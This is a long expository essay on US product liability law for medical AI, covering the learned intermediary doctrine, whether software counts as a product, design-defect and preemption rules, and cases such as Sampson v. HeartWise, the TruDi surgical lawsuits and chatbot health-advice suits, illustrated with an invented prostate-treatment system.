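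The doctrine applies only to failure-to-warn claims. Even if the company had warned the doctor perfectly, the man could still argue that the software had a design defect, unless another rule, such as preemption, blocked that claim.

### From an arthritis drug to the Third Restatement

According to Reed Smith (1998), a New York court first stated the rule in 1948. Its name comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967), which courts usually date to 1966. Maxine Cornish took chloroquine, a drug widely used for arthritis, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. The drug does this to a small percentage of patients, and nobody could predict which ones. The manufacturer argued that it had no duty to warn of a reaction that only a few unusually sensitive people would have.

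The court disagreed. A seller of hair dye can sometimes make that argument, because a warning about an allergy doesn't help a shopper who doesn't know she has it. But a patient on a prescription drug has a doctor, whom the court called "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer". If the maker tells the doctor what to look for, the doctor can watch for symptoms. In this case the doctor's role helped the patient, who kept an award of $80,000. Drug companies now use the same idea in their defence, arguing that they fulfil their duty by adequately warning the doctor.

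Almost every US jurisdiction had adopted the doctrine by 2007, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007). Many courts also apply it to medical devices, as the Alabama Supreme Court did in a 2003 case listed in Reed Smith's survey of the states.

The American Law Institute included the rule in its Third Restatement, on product liability, which Justice O'Hern's opinion in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999) quotes. Under the rule, a maker must give reasonable warnings to health care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm" by following the warnings. It must warn the patient instead if it knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be in that position. The duty to warn patients could become important for opaque software.

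### Why courts rely on the doctor

A doctor knows both the drug and the patient, so she can weigh the drug's benefits against its dangers for him. In a 1991 Arkansas case quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the court called this an "independent medical decision" on which the patient relies. The doctor can also pass on a warning better, because she can explain what a risk means for someone with the patient's condition.

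Other reasons are less convincing today. Courts worried that a patient who read technical warnings might refuse a life-saving drug. That concern fits poorly with modern consent law. They also thought drug companies had no reliable way to reach patients, but a software company could probably reach them easily, for example through the website where the hospital posts test results.

### The steps of a claim

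Suppose the prostate patient is 80. In the invented figures used earlier, the system is right for 70% of men over 75, while a doctor working alone is right for 85%. Suppose also that the developer found this in its own tests and told nobody.

The man must first show that the company had a duty to warn of this risk. Writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), Justice Groban explained that makers must warn doctors of risks that are more than negligible and that the medical profession doesn't generally know about. In a negligence claim, the patient has to prove that a reasonably prudent company would have known of the risk and warned about it. In a strict liability claim, the patient need only prove that the company could have known of it from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. The 70% figure should satisfy both tests.

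Under the doctrine, an injured patient can sue a manufacturer that failed to warn his doctor, as Groban makes clear, but he can't sue it for failing to warn him personally. If the manufacturer warned the doctor properly and she didn't tell him, his claim is against her. Sullivan and Schweikart therefore overstated the doctrine when they wrote in 2019 that it prevents an injured patient from suing a manufacturer directly.

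He must then show that any warning the company gave was inadequate, which depends partly on when and how it was given. The maker of chloroquine added a warning about eye damage to its product cards in 1960, but the jury could have found that doctors didn't regularly read them. The company did not write to all doctors until January 1963, a month after Cornish had stopped taking the drug. A developer that buried the 70% figure in a long manual while showing a confident recommendation on screen would face a similar argument.

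Finally, he must prove that a better warning would have prevented his injury. This was the question in *Himes*. Michelle Himes had severe depression, and at least nine drugs had failed to help her. Her doctor gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times. She said the device's maker had not warned the doctor that the treatment could cause permanent brain damage and memory loss, but he testified that he would have recommended it anyway. The trial judge thought this testimony ended her case.

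The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a patient can succeed by showing that her doctor would have passed on the stronger warning, and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused treatment even though the doctor still recommended it. The prudent-person standard is the objective test *Canterbury* used for consent claims.

Whether the patient's own decision counts can change who wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer had sent its warning to 100 doctors treating men like this one, and 80 had read it. Forty of those would have switched to recommending surveillance. The other 40 would still have recommended surgery but passed the warning on, and 16 of their patients would have refused the operation. The doctors' decisions alone would have prevented 40 operations, too few to show that the warning probably would have spared this man. Adding the patients'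 refusals brings the total to 56, which is more than half, so he would win.

The court listed facts relevant to what a prudent patient would do, including how ill the patient was, what alternatives existed and whether the treatment offered more than a marginal benefit. It accepted that prudent people would rarely refuse a last-resort treatment that their doctor thought necessary to save their lives. The prostate patient has a stronger argument than Himes on this point, because he had not tried surveillance, which was a reasonable alternative.

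Other states may be less generous to patients. Pharmaceutical Online (2024) reports that most courts consider only whether the doctor would have decided differently. Groban disputes this and found only a few decisions that expressly reject Himes's argument. In an Alabama case described by Hudson (2026), however, a court dismissed a patient's warning claims about a blood-clot filter because he had not alleged facts showing that his doctor would have acted differently.

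Boranian (2024), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, complains that *Himes* invites speculation. The ruling does require jurors to imagine a conversation that never happened. But what a doctor would have done with a better warning is also a guess, and she may have her own reasons for answering one way or the other when asked.

The California court did not decide what happens if the doctor would never have read the warning. Doctors may click past a message they have seen hundreds of times, so software companies could often argue that a better warning would have gone unread too. The patient's best answer would be that a warning doctors routinely ignore is inadequate, much like the product cards in *Cornish*.

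### When warning the doctor is not enough

Courts have made exceptions where the doctor plays little part in the decision. In a 1968 case about polio vaccine, the maker had to warn patients directly because no doctor at the mass immunisation clinic weighed the risks for each person. In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts required direct warnings for contraceptive pills because women usually chose the pill themselves and saw the doctor about it only once a year.

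*Perez* added an exception for advertising. Wyeth promoted Norplant, a contraceptive implant, on television and in magazines such as *Glamour*. The women who sued said that none of the advertisements mentioned side effects or the pain and scarring that removal could cause. New Jersey's highest court held, five to two, that a company that markets a prescription drug to patients must also warn them. O'Hern reasoned that a company can't claim to be unable to communicate with patients while it spends heavily on advertising to them. But courts presume that warnings that follow FDA rules are adequate unless the patient proves otherwise.

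The exception is narrow. A federal appeals court applying Texas law had already refused to make such an exception for Norplant, and as of 2007 the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon knew of no court that had followed New Jersey. But a developer that advertised its prostate system to patients in New Jersey, perhaps by urging them to choose a hospital that uses it, might have to tell them about the system's record with older men.

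*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* concerned a different duty, the maker's duty to warn the hospital. It also involved prostate surgery, performed with the da Vinci robot. The maker had told surgeons to avoid using the robot on obese patients and those with previous lower abdominal surgery (Owens, 2017). Fred Taylor was severely obese and had already had three such operations. He was also the first patient his surgeon operated on with the robot unsupervised. The operation tore his rectal wall and left him incontinent and unable to walk unaided, and he died about four years later.

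The jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. Washington's highest court nevertheless ordered a new trial, because state law requires makers to provide warnings "with the product", and the hospital had bought the robot. Hospitals decide which surgeons may use the robot and how much practice they need first. A surgeon doesn't normally pass warnings on to the hospital, so warning the surgeon did not satisfy the company's duty to warn the hospital.

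Critics see no reason to let a patient enforce a duty owed to someone else, an objection the Washington Legal Foundation (2017) quotes from the dissent. The foundation also doubts that warning the hospital could have helped Taylor, since his surgeon already had the information. But the hospital let surgeons operate alone after two supervised procedures, while other hospitals in the state required three or four, and a warning might have led it to require more supervision. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the decision an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow.

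Courts have a better reason to require makers to warn hospitals about AI than about surgical robots. A doctor who learns that a system may work badly with local patients can do little except trust it less, but the hospital can test it on its own records, turn it off for some patients, such as men over 75, or delay an update.

### Whether the doctrine covers treatment software

No appellate court appears to have applied the learned intermediary doctrine to AI that recommends treatment. The closest appellate case seems to be *Lowe v. Cerner Health Services* (2022), about software that hospitals use to record doctors' orders. A patient suffered severe complications after staff carried out his doctor's instructions at the wrong time. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the claim, finding enough evidence of a failure to warn, according to Alexander, who writes for the same defence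 blog as Boranian. The software kept records and passed on orders, so the case doesn't settle what happens when a program gives the doctor advice.

In an earlier post criticising the claim, Boranian (2022) questions what the company could have warned about. The hospital had used the software for years without incident. However, the company had received a report in 2009 that a doctor's orders were defaulting to the next morning. Complaints like this are likely to matter in AI cases too, since they can show what a developer knew.

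In a 2018 New Jersey appeal (Holland & Knight, 2018), a doctor's program had recommended two drugs that an expert considered dangerous together. The trial judge rejected the expert for knowing nothing about software. The appeal court reversed because the issue was whether the drugs were safe together, not how the program worked. This was a malpractice claim, so the doctrine wasn't at issue.

A court might doubt that the doctrine covers software, because the Restatement's rule is for drugs and devices that a company can legally sell only on prescription, and nobody prescribes the prostate system. That may not matter much, since the judges in *Taylor* accepted that the surgeon was the intermediary between a surgical robot's maker and the patient, even though nobody prescribes a robot as they would a tablet.

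A harder question is whether the software is a product. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* notes that most US decisions have suggested that intangible information is not a product. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, argue that software regulated by the FDA seems to count as a medical product. If they are right, the doctrine should cover a version of the prostate system that is a device. It is less certain to cover a version exempt from FDA regulation. The developer of that version may deny that it sells a product, and the patient would then have to sue for negligence. A court could still borrow the doctrine's reasoning, because a doctor stands between the company and the patient either way.

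Some companies have tried to get similar protection by contract. Medical Xpress (2009) described software contracts with "learned intermediary" clauses, which made clinicians responsible for noticing errors, such as a program wrongly removing warnings about fatal drug allergies. Such a clause may determine whether the hospital or the company bears a loss, but it shouldn't bind a patient who never agreed to it. Most of these contracts also barred hospitals from openly discussing problems with the software, so a doctor might not have heard about a fault that the company knew about.

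### What an adequate warning would say

Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* points out that AI's probabilistic outputs complicate traditional warnings. The developer of the prostate system can't tell the doctor which ten men in 100 the system will get wrong. But *Cornish* required a warning even though nobody could predict which patients would lose their sight. The developer must therefore disclose the risks it knows about, but it doesn't have to predict each error.

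A warning that "AI can make mistakes" would add little, because doctors already know that. A useful warning has to specify when mistakes are more likely or what the doctor can do about them. The table gives examples for the prostate system.

| What the developer knows or could find out | What it could tell the doctor | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| The system is right for 70% of men over 75 | This figure, shown whenever she opens the record of a man that age | Rely more on her own judgement |
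| It does badly when the biopsy report is missing | An alert that the report is missing | Add the report before using the advice |
| Phrases in referral letters can change the recommendation | Advice to run the system again without the letter | Compare the two results |
| It is wrong for ten men in 100, often for no known reason | The overall error rate | Little for this particular man |

In the third row, the company's duty to warn depends on what it could have known. Suppose the words "for surgery" in a letter produced the recommendation, and the developer did not know this could happen. Misleading hints can sway language models, so if the prostate system uses one to read letters, the man can argue that an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. If no test available at the time could have found it, the company had no duty to warn of it.

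A general disclaimer may not protect developers. Lanphear, a defence lawyer writing about consumer health tools, expects patients to argue that "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is inadequate if the product's design invites that use. In a disclaimer for doctors, the developer might advise them to use their own judgement. That is good advice, but a doctor wouldn't learn from it that her judgement is better than the system's for men over 75.

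The warning must also keep up with the evidence. Doctors first described chloroquine's effect on the retina in 1959, and the connection became clearer as more cases appeared. The court left the jury to decide whether the company should have acted sooner. A software developer may learn about problems much faster if hospitals send it their results, and a jury could reasonably expect it to respond faster too.

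### Whether a doctor can judge advice she can't see into

Critics argue that the learned intermediary doctrine assumes an expertise that doctors don't have when they use opaque AI. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, warns that patients are more likely to go without fair compensation if courts rely on doctors' expertise and FDA review to protect them. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, describes a "categorical mismatch" between the doctrine and generative AI. The doctrine presumes that the doctor can evaluate the risks, but a language model can produce convincing false evidence that a doctor in a busy clinic has little chance of checking.

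Xu's main example is less persuasive than the argument. An 82-year-old man needs apixaban, a drug that prevents strokes. Patients who meet at least two of three criteria for age, weight and kidney function should get the lower dose, and he meets all three. The AI recommends the higher dose and cites guidelines that don't exist. The doctor approves it, and the man has a severe haemorrhage. But the criteria are on the drug's label and his details are in his record, so she could have caught the mistake without knowing how the AI works. The doctor in the prostate case has no similar label to check when deciding whether her patient should have surgery.

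Defence lawyers think the doctrine still suits AI. An article in Innovations Magazine (2022) argues that a doctor remains better placed than an untrained patient to understand and weigh the risks of an AI device. The law firm DarrowEverett says in *What If Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Mean That Skynet Is Your Hospital's Next Electronic Health Record* that the doctrine "would function well" for hospital AI, and that staff should treat the AI as a tool they must control. On this view, a doctor judges an AI recommendation much as she judges a drug, by considering its known risks and the individual patient.

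Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) suggests that AI could strengthen the learned intermediary doctrine, because the case for it is better when a doctor and an AI system agree. But the argument concerns drug makers, who would rely on both to interpret their warnings. Agreement also means little if one has simply followed the other.

The comparison with drugs shows that opacity alone shouldn't defeat the doctrine. The doctors in Cornish couldn't have known why chloroquine harms some patients and not others, yet the court still thought warning them would be useful. But unlike a drug, the prostate system takes over part of the doctor's independent decision, which is what justifies the doctrine.

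The Restatement's wording offers a way to settle this, because it requires only that the doctor be in a position to reduce the risk, not that she understand the product. She can reduce the risk if the company warns her about the system's errors in men over 75. She can't if nobody can recognise the errors, and a company that sells its system as more reliable than doctors, and encourages hospitals to follow it, has reason to know that. A court could then require the company to warn the patient too. He couldn't spot the error either, but he could ask for a second opinion from a doctor who doesn't use the system.

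This dispute matters most when the company gave the doctor a good warning and she neither acted on it nor passed it on. The doctrine then leaves the patient with a claim against her but none against the company for failing to warn him. The doctrine doesn't protect the company if it hid the 70% figure from her. If nobody could have known that the words "for surgery" would affect the recommendation, the company had nothing to disclose, so abandoning the doctrine wouldn't help the patient, and his complaint would be about the design.

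### Advice that goes straight to the patient

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish AI that clinicians use from AI that advises patients directly. When a clinician uses the AI, they think the learned intermediary doctrine "may still shield" the developer, though they acknowledge the doubts about black boxes. When the AI advises patients directly, the developer can't rely on having warned an intermediary, because there isn't one. They consider it unsettled whether strict liability, negligence or some other theory would then apply.

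Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it. In another 2024 study, ChatGPT's answer was that patients could safely combine Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment, with the heart drug verapamil, though the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. A doctor or pharmacist who saw that answer could have corrected it, but a patient at home may have nobody to check it.

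If the man with prostate cancer had asked the system himself, the developer would have had to make its warning clear to someone with no medical training. If he had then taken the system's answer to his doctor, and she had examined him and made her own recommendation, a court would have had to decide whether she had become an intermediary for a product she didn't choose and whose maker had never warned her. The developer would have had a weak claim to the doctrine's protection, because it had warned only the patient.

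## Claims against the software maker in US courts

Even if the developer warned the prostate doctor properly, her patient can sue over the software itself. He would probably allege a design defect, for example that the developer trained the system on the records of too few older men. But strict liability applies only to products, so he must persuade the court that the software is a product. If he fails, he can still sue for negligence, though the developer may argue that it owed a duty only to the hospital that bought the system.

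### Whether software is a product

The Third Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible personal property, and Duffourc and Gerke report that courts disagree about whether data qualify. They point out, in the patient's favour, that commercial law treats software as a good and that states tax it as one.

Judges also hesitate to hold anyone strictly liable for information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for dangerous misinformation in a book. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), by contrast, the trial court found a printed approach chart defective after a fatal plane crash in which the pilot had relied on it. Evans and Pasquale discuss both cases and call *Jeppesen* an anomaly.

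The developer of the prostate system could argue that its output, "surgery", is also information, like a sentence in a textbook. Evans and Pasquale would answer that the training data are part of the software's design. The man's claim would then concern how the developer built the software rather than the information it gave his doctor.

One argument for treating the software as a product rather than a service relies on the FDA's powers. Congress gave the agency power over products such as drugs and devices, and left medical services to the states. The FDA can therefore regulate software only by classifying it as a device, which is a kind of product. A state court that called the same software a service would be implying that the FDA had exceeded its powers. Whether the agency has done so is a question for the federal courts, and judges usually defer to the agency on technical classifications.

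The argument that software is a product because a federal statute classifies it as a device is persuasive, but a state court could accept that classification and still hold that state tort law defines "product" differently. The developer would then have to explain why its device deserves special treatment, since patients routinely bring product liability claims over other medical devices.

The argument that software is a service gives developers another reason to stay outside FDA regulation. Evans and Pasquale ask why a rational developer would not label its software as a tool whose advice doctors review independently, claim the Cures Act exemption, and then tell a court that it sells a service. A doctor who relied mainly on the advice would be using the software in a way the label ruled out, so the blame would fall on her.

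Courts have recently become more willing to treat software as a product, at least in cases about chatbots. Megan Garcia brought a wrongful death suit against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the judge treated the app as a product so long as the alleged defect was in its design and not in the ideas or expressions within it. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes the decision as a sign of a possible shift.

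The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and so had to assume that the claimant's allegations were true. The court did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death, and a decision by one federal trial court doesn't bind other courts. If they adopt the same distinction, the prostate patient would do better to complain about the training data, which are clearly a matter of design. A complaint that the system gave bad advice might not count as a complaint about design.

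If the man won this argument, the developer's liability would still depend partly on how carefully it designed the system. Duffourc and Gerke explain that strict liability and negligence overlap in design cases, because a court can't decide whether a design was defective without judging the maker's choices. The man would gain more from not having to establish a duty of care. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello lists as an open question whether developers owe patients any duty when a clinician makes the final decision.

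### Finding a safer design for a black box

Under an older test for design defects, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test doesn't suit the prostate system, because ordinary people have little idea how safe such software should be. Most courts would probably use a risk-utility test, at least in part. In 2010 South Carolina's highest court counted 35 states that did so, out of 46 that recognised strict product liability. Under this test, the court weighs the product's usefulness against the likelihood of harm. It also considers whether the maker could have removed the danger with the technology of the time, and how that would have affected the product's cost and usefulness.

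The patient usually also has to identify a reasonable alternative design that was available when the developer sold the software. Some alternatives can be identified without knowing how the model works. Evans and Pasquale point out that the developer could nearly always have used a larger or more representative training set. A jury would have to decide whether that was reasonable, given the cost and delay. The developer might answer that hospitals had few suitable records of men over 75, or that collecting them would have delayed a system that already helped younger men.

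The developer could have programmed the system to give no recommendation for men over 75, a simpler alternative that avoids that dispute. This change would cost very little, and the man could prove the need for it with accuracy figures alone. In the invented example, the system is wrong about 30 of every 100 men in this age group, and doctors working alone are wrong about 15.

He must still prove that the alternative would have spared him. Even if the system is wrong about every man the doctors get wrong, the doctors would have chosen correctly for 15 of the 30 men the system harmed, so his chance of avoiding surgery was at least 50%. He needs slightly more than that to win, so he should look for evidence that his own doctor leaned towards surveillance before she saw the advice.

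A man of 60 would find this much harder. In his age group, the system is wrong about only eight men in 100. If doctors would have been wrong about the same eight, switching the system off would have saved none of them. Mello raises this problem for any field where clinicians do better with AI than without it.

The younger man needs to show a flaw that affected him in particular. Suppose an expert runs the system again without the referral letter that contained the words "for surgery", and the recommendation changes to surveillance. The expert has found both a flaw and a possible alternative, which is to keep the system from reading referral letters. The developer could reply that the letters also contain useful facts and that the system would make more mistakes without them. The expert could test that too, with enough patient records.

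To run either test, the expert needs the software version the hospital used that day and the exact inputs. Mello advises hospitals to keep records of inputs, outputs and versions in case they need them in court. Without these records, the patient may be unable to show what went wrong.

Evans and Pasquale also propose a manufacturing defect claim based on the system's opacity. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker was careful. Suppose the developer avoided FDA regulation by saying that it intended doctors to be able to review the basis for the system's advice. The patient's lawyer could ask the doctor to explain to the jury how the system reached its recommendation. Evans and Pasquale argue that if she couldn't, the lawyer would have proved the defect.

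This claim is weaker if the doctor ignored information that the developer gave her. It fails if the developer never intended the system to be explainable, because a black box that works as designed has no manufacturing defect. The patient must also prove that the missing explanation caused his injury, and experiments have seldom found that explanations help clinicians catch bad advice. His chances are best if an accurate explanation would have exposed an obvious mistake, such as reliance on the phrase in the letter.

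A plaintiff may also have trouble working out whom to sue. Duffourc and Gerke suggest that a company that wrote part of the code or chose the training data might count as a component maker. Such a company can be liable if its component was defective, but usually not if it followed the main developer's specifications and had no reason to know that the design was flawed.

Finally, the developer may argue that its software was "unavoidably unsafe". Among other things, it would have to show that even the best available testing and research could not have made the system safe for its intended use. This defense might work for errors that nobody can predict, but it should not work for the errors in men over 75, which the developer could have prevented by withholding the advice.

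### When federal approval bars the claim

Federal preemption can defeat even a good design claim. A federal statute bars states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. Whether the statute blocks a patient's lawsuit depends largely on how the device reached the market, as two US Supreme Court cases show.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had let the maker sell it through 510(k) clearance because it was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The Supreme Court allowed her design claim to proceed because the FDA had not required any particular design, so a verdict against the maker would not conflict with a federal requirement.

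In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a man's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, in which the FDA reviews evidence that a device is safe and effective. After approval, the maker needs the agency's permission for any design change that affects safety. The Supreme Court held that a jury could not demand a safer design than the one the FDA had approved. Patients can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement, for example by selling a device that did not match the approved design, and state law provides a remedy for the same failure.

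Duffourc and Gerke expect courts to apply the same distinction to AI devices. If so, preemption will seldom protect developers, because most AI devices have not gone through premarket approval. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* reports that the FDA has authorised at least 1,357 devices with AI, and that their makers can cite older devices without AI when seeking authorisation.

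The table combines this rule with Evans and Pasquale's argument about product status.

| How the prostate system reached the market | What the FDA reviewed | Does federal law bar a design claim? | Is the system a product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Evidence that it is safe and effective | Usually | Probably |
| 510(k) clearance | Its similarity to an older device | Usually not | Probably |
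| Exempt under the Cures Act | Nothing | No | Unclear |

The patient is in the best position if the FDA cleared the system as equivalent to an older one. The agency's involvement then helps him show that the software is a product, and its review was too limited to bar his claim. This result is partly justified, because a lawsuit is most useful where the regulator has checked least. But by the same reasoning he should also have a strong claim over exempt software, which the FDA has not checked at all, and exempt software is the most doubtful case for product status.

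### Sampson v. HeartWise

Lawyers and journalists discussing medical AI often cite *Alicia Marie Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023. The full opinion, available on FindLaw, is more complicated than most accounts of it.

Joshua Sampson's father had died at 56 of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Sampson's sister, a nurse, recommended a local clinic that used a screening programme from a company called HeartWise. In August 2015 staff at the clinic gave Sampson, who was 29, a series of tests, including an ultrasound of his heart. They sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into software that classified each result as "normal" or "abnormal".

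The report listed the ultrasound measurements as normal. According to a footnote in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (on Justia), one of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images themselves before Sampson died. He believed HeartWise had never received them. In September, a nurse practitioner at the clinic reviewed the report with Sampson. His mother, who was present, said the nurse practitioner essentially told him he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days later. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition, but not the one that had killed his father.

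His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial judge rejected all her claims without a trial, and she appealed.

| Claim | Result on appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Lost | Interpretation was the doctors' job, and she had no evidence of a mistake in HeartWise's own work |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that its website helped persuade her husband to go |
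| Fraud by the clinic | Lost | He had already made his appointment when he saw the material in its waiting room |
| Malpractice by the clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the trial judge to dismiss this claim |

The negligence claim against HeartWise failed partly because its licence agreement left final decisions about patient care to the clinic. Alicia Sampson had accused the company of misreading the tests, missing the diagnosis and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist. The court held that these tasks belonged to the doctors.

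But the court did not say that the licence protected HeartWise from every negligence claim. It said the company was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols in its software. It also agreed that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. Alicia Sampson's complaint did not allege a data-entry error or an inaccurate protocol, and her experts had not found either. Her cardiologist testified that HeartWise had built the programme for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have used it on a man of 29, but he said he was not criticising HeartWise. On appeal she argued that the company had designed the programme negligently, but she had not pleaded that either.

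The court also gave a reason specific to Alabama. Her allegations were about medical care, which a state malpractice statute governs, and she had conceded that the statute did not cover HeartWise.

The fraud claim concerned HeartWise's marketing, including a brochure that promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. The evidence was mixed on whether the website influenced Sampson's decision to go. His mother thought the family had read it together beforehand, but she also said he would have gone on his sister's advice alone. The court left that question to a jury. It did not decide whether HeartWise's statements were false or whether they led to his death, because the company had not raised those points before the trial judge.

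The court revived the malpractice claim for a purely procedural reason, so it did not decide whether the doctors should have questioned the report. One justice would not have revived the claim, because Alicia Sampson had not first asked the trial judge to correct the error.

In the Axios article *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) reports only that the developer escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. The article omits the revived fraud and malpractice claims and the lack of evidence that the protocol was faulty. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) report that the case against the doctors could continue, but they attribute this to the allegation that the doctors should have examined the software's output more carefully, and they don't mention fraud. They also write that the software "wrongly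 classified" the patient as normal, which nobody had proved. Neither of Alicia Sampson's experts testified that the software should have flagged a problem in the measurements it received.

We can also learn little about opaque models from the case, because HeartWise's software applied fixed protocols that a university researcher had developed. An expert with access to those protocols could have compared them with the medical literature, but could not check in the same way why a learned model classified a result as normal.

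The prostate patient should plead a specific flaw in the system's design and find an expert who will testify to it. If he claims only that the system failed to diagnose him properly, the developer could answer that diagnosis was the doctor's job. He should also keep copies of any advertising he saw before choosing the hospital. If the developer told the public that its system is more reliable than a doctor, a jury would have good reason to doubt its claim in court that it merely supplies information to doctors.

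### Fifty-one decisions about software injuries

*Sampson* is one of the cases in Mello and Guha's review. They looked at 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software. Some of those decisions were unrelated to medicine, and few involved AI, so the review mostly shows how judges treat ordinary software.

The medical cases fell into three groups. The first involved software that manages care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the patient's side blamed a badly designed screen in software for doctors' orders. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the patient's side alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software in this group did administrative work, the patients could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice.

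The second group, which includes *Sampson*, involved doctors who consulted software before making decisions. It is the closest to the prostate case, and courts disagreed about whether developers were liable. Some allowed negligence claims against them. In one non-medical case, a court dismissed design defect claims because it thought algorithms were not products and feared that liability might restrict free speech.

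The third group of cases involved software inside devices such as surgical robots and implants. In one, an infusion pump gave a patient a lethal dose of morphine because it had been reprogrammed incorrectly. Claimants who sued the device makers often lost because they treated the malfunction itself as the defect, while courts wanted them to identify the design flaw that had caused it.

Mello and Guha expect this requirement to be especially burdensome for AI because it is hard to understand how a model produced its output. They also found that courts did not seem to distinguish AI from traditional software. The developer of a black-box model could therefore cite *Sampson* as precedent, even though HeartWise's protocols were very different from a learned model. The patient's lawyer would have to explain the difference to the judge.

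The review covers only cases that reached a written decision. Mello notes that few negligent injuries lead to a claim, and some claims settle before a judge writes a decision. Some patients with good claims against developers may therefore have received money in cases that don't appear in the review.

### Lawsuits over AI in surgery

Two lawsuits in Texas concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that the system would use machine learning. The same surgeon operated on Erin Ralph in 2022 and Donna Fernihough in 2023. Each alleges that she had a stroke after damage to a carotid artery and that the system's AI contributed. Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to the system.

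Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its current owner told Reuters that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury. Both suits were still in progress when Reuters reported on them in early 2026, and no court had decided whether the AI was defective.

Ralph tried to learn more before she sued. She had evidence from the surgeon and from the company that monitored her nerves during the operation, but neither explained what had gone wrong. Her lawyer wanted to question Acclarent about who had supplied the AI and why Acclarent had added it, and the trial judge agreed. In June 2024 the Texas Court of Appeals overturned that order in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, because Ralph had not shown that the benefit of questioning Acclarent before a lawsuit outweighed the burden on the company.

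The court's reasoning concerned a Texas rule on questioning before a lawsuit, and it applies to any product. Ralph's lawyer already knew of a voluntary recall and of complaints that surgeons had ended up in the wrong place. Acclarent had also offered a sworn statement naming the AI supplier. The court thought this was enough for Ralph to decide whether to sue.

Her position still shows why opacity can cause a claimant problems from the start. She had only two weeks left to file when the court ruled. Her lawyer feared that Acclarent would move the case to federal court and immediately ask the judge to dismiss it, perhaps on grounds of preemption. To avoid dismissal, she would have to describe a defect in software she had not been able to examine. Bishop, in *AI Litigation Update*, predicts that other courts will probably allow the kind of questioning the trial judge ordered. The appeal court's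 decision makes that less likely in Texas before a lawsuit begins, but a claimant who has sued can use the ordinary rules for obtaining documents and testimony.

The TruDi claimants have one advantage over the prostate patient, because the system was on sale for about three years before it had AI. They can offer the earlier version as a safer alternative design without explaining how the AI works. One of the lawsuits alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the AI was added.

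The evidence for that is weak so far. Before the company added AI, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, or about 25 a year, up from fewer than three. But Reuters gives no figures for how many operations used the system. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate of problems per operation would have barely changed. The FDA also warns that such reports can't establish what caused an injury, and that it sometimes receives several about the same incident.

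These cases also involve a device that guides a surgeon during an operation, not one that advises her whether to operate. A surgeon who sees the wrong position on the screen has little chance to check it. The prostate doctor had days or weeks to question the system's recommendation, so its developer has a better argument that she was at fault.

### Lawsuits over health advice from chatbots

Lawyers are also testing product liability claims over general-purpose chatbots. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes courts applying terms such as "product" and "defect" to AI platforms after using them in lawsuits over social media. In July 2026 Scott Winters of Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (The News International,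 *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims*, 2026).

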